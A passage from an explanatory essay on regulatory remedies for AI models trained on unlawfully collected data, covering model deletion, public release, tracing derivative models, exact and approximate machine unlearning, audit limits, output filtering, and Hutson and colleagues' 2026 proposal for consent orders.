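Straub would usually require the company to release the model to the public, or at least to nonprofits and government agencies. The company could keep using it, but so could its competitors. Straub thinks this might deter companies more than deletion does, because employees can use what they remember to build another model after a deletion, but sharing the model takes away the company's lead over its competitors. He also fears that deletion would encourage developers to move to countries outside the FTC's jurisdiction.

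Public release removes the company's advantage without destroying anything, so it could work well for a harmless model built from improperly collected data. It would be a poor response to a facial recognition model trained on photos taken without consent, because it would let more people identify the victims. Straub proposes removing personal data before release, restricting sensitive material to researchers and deleting algorithms that have no public benefit. But cleaning the dataset would not stop the model from recognizing the victims' faces.

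## Can deletion be traced and verified, and could unlearning replace it?

A company can usually find the affected models only if it kept good records, and an agency mostly has to rely on the company's word that they were destroyed. Unlearning can replace deletion if the company retrains without the unlawful data, but for a large model that is expensive unless the developer organized the data before training to make removal easier. Cheaper methods leave doubt about what the model still contains.

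### Finding the affected models

If a company collected photos without consent, its engineers may have merged them with other photos, removed duplicates and saved the result as a new dataset under a new name. Several teams may have trained models on that dataset, and some may have started from another team's model. An investigator needs a record of each step to find every affected model, and many companies cannot easily retrace those steps. Cobun Zweifel-Keegan of the International Association of Privacy Professionals told CyberScoop that AI systems "are not designed to be rolled back to certain points in time".

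An investigator without records can use a membership inference test, which queries a model about a particular record and looks for unusual confidence, which suggests that the record was in the training set. According to Hutson and colleagues, such tests can do better than chance even after a company has tried to remove the record. That might justify a closer look, but it is weak evidence for destroying a valuable model. The investigator also has to know which records and which models to test.

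A company with poor records could argue that nobody can prove which of its models used the data. Proponents of deletion reject this defense because it would reward companies for keeping no records. Winters's 2023 warning about "overinclusive" deletion puts the risk on the company. An agency could presume that a model used the data unless the company shows otherwise.

That rule is reasonable when the company controls the evidence, but it makes the remedy less proportionate, since a company could lose models that never used the data. An agency could reduce this risk by applying the presumption only to models that could plausibly have used the data. For example, a company that took people's photos would have to account for its face recognition models but not its speech transcription models.

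### Confirming that the models are gone

Deleting a model's files is easy, but proving that no copy remains is much harder. Copies may be stored in backups, on rented servers or on an engineer's laptop, and each works as well as the original.

The usual evidence of deletion is a written statement that a company officer signs under penalty of perjury. This makes a named person legally responsible for the claim, so if a copy turns up later, the agency can pursue the false statement as well as the breach of the order. But the statement does not prove that the officer knew about every copy or that the company identified the right models. An honest officer can swear to something untrue if the company's records are bad. Clarifai's assurance that it had deleted the models trained on OkCupid photos has at least these weaknesses.

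An inspector could learn more by examining backups, access logs and the software that runs the company's product. If the product gives the same unusual answers as the model the company was ordered to delete, the company has probably kept that model. Comparing answers can reveal a model that is in use, but not one in storage.

The scope of the Ring order's exception for technical infeasibility depends on what counts as deletion. Erasing a model's files is nearly always feasible, so the exception might cover only copies that Ring could not reach, such as software on a device that no longer connects to the internet. But if deletion could mean removing the recordings' influence while keeping the model, the exception might cover almost any neural network. The narrow reading fits the order better, since it required Ring to delete models and algorithms as well as recordings. Even so, an exception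 for infeasibility gives companies some reason to build systems that are hard to take apart.

### Copies and derivative models

Destroying a model's weights leaves intact any models that people have already made from it. A developer can fine-tune a model by training it further for a particular job, and the new version keeps much of what the original learned. A developer can also distill a model by training a second, usually smaller one on its outputs. The second model may never have been trained on the unlawful data, but it can still acquire abilities that the data helped produce.

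Hutson and colleagues want deletion and unlearning orders to cover these "progeny models". Companies would have to list every derivative, then patch or retrain each one until the contested data no longer affects it. Without such a rule, a company could distill its model into a new one, delete the original and use the new one in much the same way.

They cite Everalbum to show that the FTC already expects this, but the case is weak support. Everalbum had to delete models developed "using" the photos, and a company could argue that it developed a distilled model using only another model's answers. The Rite Aid order's wording, "derived in whole or in part", supports their claim better.

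An order that covers derivatives also extends the "no bad bytes" problem to them. Each new model may depend less on the unlawful data than the last, but a strict order would require deleting them all. An order generally binds only the company and those acting with it, so it cannot recall a model that strangers have downloaded. Lee's supply-chain objection also applies if the derivatives belong to innocent customers.

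There is disagreement about whether a model trained on another model's output should count as tainted. *AI Model Disgorgement* (Achille, Kearns and colleagues, 2023) describes a "clean room" method that assumes it need not. Four researchers at Amazon, which owns Ring, wrote the article, and PNAS published it in 2024. In their method, a developer trains an image generator on the original data, has it produce synthetic images as unlike the originals as possible, and trains the final model only on those. Hutson and colleagues' rule could treat that final model as a derivative. When Achille and colleagues tried the method on a flower classification task, accuracy fell from 96% to 52%, so it was of little use in 2023, though they expected it to improve.

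### Exact unlearning

Exact unlearning means retraining all or part of a model so that the removed data has no influence on it. The simplest version is to remove the unlawful records from the dataset and retrain from scratch. This differs little from deletion, because a company that deletes a model can usually rebuild it from lawful data. The main difference is that the old model might stay in service until the new one is ready, which would spare customers an interruption.

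In *Machine Unlearning*, Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2019) proposed a faster method called SISA ("Sharded, Isolated, Sliced, and Aggregated") training. The developer divides the data into separate groups, called shards, and trains a small model on each. To answer a question, the system combines the small models' answers, for instance by majority vote. To remove a record, the developer retrains only the model trained on that record's shard. The developer can save more time by training on each shard one slice at a time and storing a copy of the model before each slice. Retraining can then start from the last copy made before the record was used.

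Tests of SISA used 20 shards of 50 slices each. On a dataset of purchases, handling eight removal requests was 4.63 times faster than retraining from scratch. On images of house numbers, handling 18 requests was 2.45 times faster. Accuracy fell by less than two percentage points in both tests. On ImageNet, a large collection of labeled photographs, handling 39 requests was only 1.36 times faster, and accuracy fell by 19.45 points. Starting from a model already trained on other images reduced that loss to about two points, but any unlawful data in the starting model would remain.

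The savings depend on where the unlawful records are. Suppose a developer has 20 equal shards and removes *n* records in one batch. If the records are scattered at random, the expected number of shards to retrain is 20 × (1 − 0.95ⁿ). Ignoring slices, this gives:

| Records to remove | Location | Shards to retrain | Share of full retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Any shard | 1 | 5% |
| 10 | Scattered at random | About 8 | About 40% |
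| 60 | Scattered at random | About 19 | About 95% |
| 60 | All in one shard | 1 | 5% |

Bourtoule and colleagues found that sharding stops saving time at about three requests per shard, which here means 60 requests in total. They designed SISA for individuals who want their own data removed. An enforcement case may involve millions of records, and if these are scattered across the training data, every shard will contain some of them, even if there are thousands of shards.

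A developer can avoid this by keeping each data source in its own shard. If one source turns out to be unlawful, the developer can delete its shard and the model trained on it with little further work. But Achille and colleagues warn that a model trained on a single kind of data tends to be biased, and that combining many such models can severely reduce performance. The developer also has to guess which data a future violation will involve. Sorting the data by supplier would not help much if the unlawful records were children's records and every supplier had provided some of them.

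Forgetting one training example can take 0.3% of the time needed to retrain a model from scratch, according to a chart in Achille and colleagues' article. The figure comes from an experiment on seven image classification tasks in *SAFE*, by Dukler, Bowman and colleagues (2023). They froze a trained image model and trained small add-on modules, called adapters, on up to 256 shards of the data. To remove an example, they retrained only the adapters that had used it. The models with the fastest removal also made more errors than a model trained on all the data together.

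Hutson and colleagues describe the 0.3% as a share of the cost of "rebuilding the entire model", which makes the result sound more general than it is. The experiment did not remove anything from the underlying frozen model. If the unlawful data had gone into that model, retraining the adapters would not have removed it.

Developers also have to shard the data before training. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024, revised October 2025) points out that nobody can add sharding afterward to a model such as Meta's Llama 3 405B, which Meta did not train that way. It adds that most removal methods come from work on older kinds of AI and take a great deal of computation at the scale of generative models. The experiments above date from 2019 to 2023 and involved classifiers, so they are weak evidence about what a developer could do with a large language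 model today.

Where exact unlearning is affordable, it avoids the valuation that Wilf-Townsend's test requires, because retraining without the data removes whatever the data contributed. That makes it closer than deletion to traditional disgorgement. But it deters less than deletion, because a company that might escape detection and keep everything risks only losing the benefit of the data and paying for retraining.

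### What can an auditor prove?

An auditor of a sharded system can check which records went into each shard and repeat the retraining to see whether it produces the same weights, but these checks prove less than they seem to.

Each training step is based on the average of a small batch of examples, and different batches can produce almost the same step. Thudi, Jia and colleagues (2021), in *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning*, showed how a dishonest company could exploit this. In its training log, the company replaces each batch that contains an unlawful record with a batch that has none but produces nearly the same step. The edited log appears to show that the company never used the records, although the model is unchanged. An auditor who repeats the steps may not detect the substitution, because auditors have to tolerate small numerical differences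 between computers.

Thudi and colleagues found such substitutions for standard models and datasets. They concluded that neither the weights nor the log can prove unlearning. A company can prove at most that it followed a particular procedure, and only if outsiders can examine how it did so.

This is a problem for Hutson and colleagues, who want orders to specify SISA-style retraining with reproducible weights before and after. They cite Thudi and colleagues in support, including a remark that reproducing a computation shows its "plausibility". But Thudi and colleagues then explain why plausibility isn't enough when the company being checked has a motive to cheat.

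The proposal could still work if the auditor controlled the retraining. The auditor would inspect the cleaned data, choose the order of the batches and run the computation from scratch, so the company could not substitute anything. The auditor would still have to trust the company not to keep a copy of the old model elsewhere. Both versions of the model should also stay confidential. In a 2021 study cited by Hutson and colleagues, attackers compared a model before and after unlearning to infer whose data it had once used.

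### Approximate unlearning and output suppression

Approximate unlearning adjusts the finished model's weights to resemble those of a model never trained on the unwanted records. One method partly reverses training by changing the weights to make the model worse at predicting those records. It then trains the model briefly on the remaining records to preserve its other abilities. Another method adds random noise to the weights that are most important for the unwanted records.

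These methods can save a lot of computing. In one experiment that Hutson and colleagues describe, Ronen Eldan and Mark Russinovich needed about one GPU-hour (an hour's work by a single AI chip) to make a seven-billion-parameter language model apparently forget the Harry Potter books. The model's original training had taken 184,000 GPU-hours.

It is hard to verify that such a method has worked. The obvious check is to compare the adjusted model with one retrained without the data, but that requires the retraining the company was trying to avoid. *Machine Unlearning via Information Theoretic Regularization* (2025) calls definitions based on this comparison "generally not auditable" and proposes a statistical test of outputs instead. An auditor can also use membership inference or question the model about the removed material. These tests can show that unlearning failed, but a model may pass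 only because the auditor asked the wrong questions. People can sometimes recover material that a developer believed it had removed.

Output suppression leaves the knowledge in place and tries to stop the model from revealing it. A developer can train the model to refuse certain requests, give it standing instructions, or run its answers through a separate filter. New instructions or an updated filter can take effect within minutes. An auditor can easily test whether the system blocks a list of forbidden answers, but not whether it would block every rewording. Anyone who has the weights can run the model without the filter.

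Bogen and colleagues argue that removal and suppression solve different problems. Suppressing outputs with a filter leaves the data in the model, and removing the data does not guarantee that the model will stop producing similar material. They give the example of CommonCanvas, an image generator that can draw Mickey Mouse on request even though its developers did not train it on unlicensed copyrighted pictures of him. Its training data did include personal photographs in which he appeared. Similarly, a model retrained without one person's medical records might still infer that person's condition from what it learned about similar patients. Suppression also requires a filter that can recognize the material it blocks, such as pictures of Spiderman.

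The choice of method should depend on what the company did wrong. If it obtained the data unlawfully, a filter leaves it with most of the benefit, and only removal addresses the violation. If the harm is that the model reveals someone's address, a good filter may protect that person better than retraining would, especially if the address also appears in lawful data.

### Hutson's position in 2026

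Hutson and colleagues call unlearning a "partial remedy" that belongs alongside independent oversight, collecting less data and limiting its use. They argue that an order's severity should match the risk to people and the seriousness of the violation. They restate Hutson and Winters's case for deletion, then discuss Wilf-Townsend's criticism that deletion can be disproportionate. They adopt much of his answer, including the suggestion that a settlement should treat negligent and willful misuse differently.

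Their proposed settlement would require the company to remove the unlawful data's influence from the model if feasible, and to delete the model if not. For example, a social media company that trained a model on biometric data without consent could retrain or adjust the model instead of shutting it down. If the company missed its deadline, partial or full deletion would follow. Broader deletion might also be appropriate if the violation was widespread or the company could not separate lawful data from unlawful data.

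Investigators would ask a company whether it can remove a person's data on request and, if not, why not. They would also ask for diagrams of how it divides its data and for evidence that its retraining is reproducible. Later deletion requests could also require the company to update its models, perhaps within 30 days. A 20-year consent order could require a report each time.

Making deletion a fallback concedes the critics' main point about proportionality. Hutson and colleagues accept that deleting a whole model over one person's data among billions of records would be extreme, and that the threat of deletion could discourage innovation. They also acknowledge that taking a popular service offline could harm society.

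They still keep part of the 2024 position. Deletion remains available, and a company that cannot trace or separate its data still risks losing the whole model, much as Winters had warned. Under the Ring order, infeasibility could excuse a company from deleting a model, but under their proposal it is the reason to delete one. They also demand that orders cover derivative models, which goes beyond the clearest reading of most FTC orders.

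The proposal's strictness depends on what counts as removal. Hutson and colleagues write that only exact or certified methods, meaning those with a mathematical guarantee, can defensibly assure a regulator who takes erasure literally. Yet they would let consent orders allow approximate methods, provided the company tests the results and adds filters. Almost any company can claim that removal is feasible if approximate methods count, so deletion will be rare. If only exact methods count, most large models now in use would need full retraining or deletion, because their developers did not prepare them for anything less demanding. An agency could settle this by requiring exact removal when the company obtained the data unlawfully and accepting approximate methods for minor or accidental violations.

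The article is evidence of how Hutson's thinking has developed, but not of Winters's, since Winters is not one of its authors.
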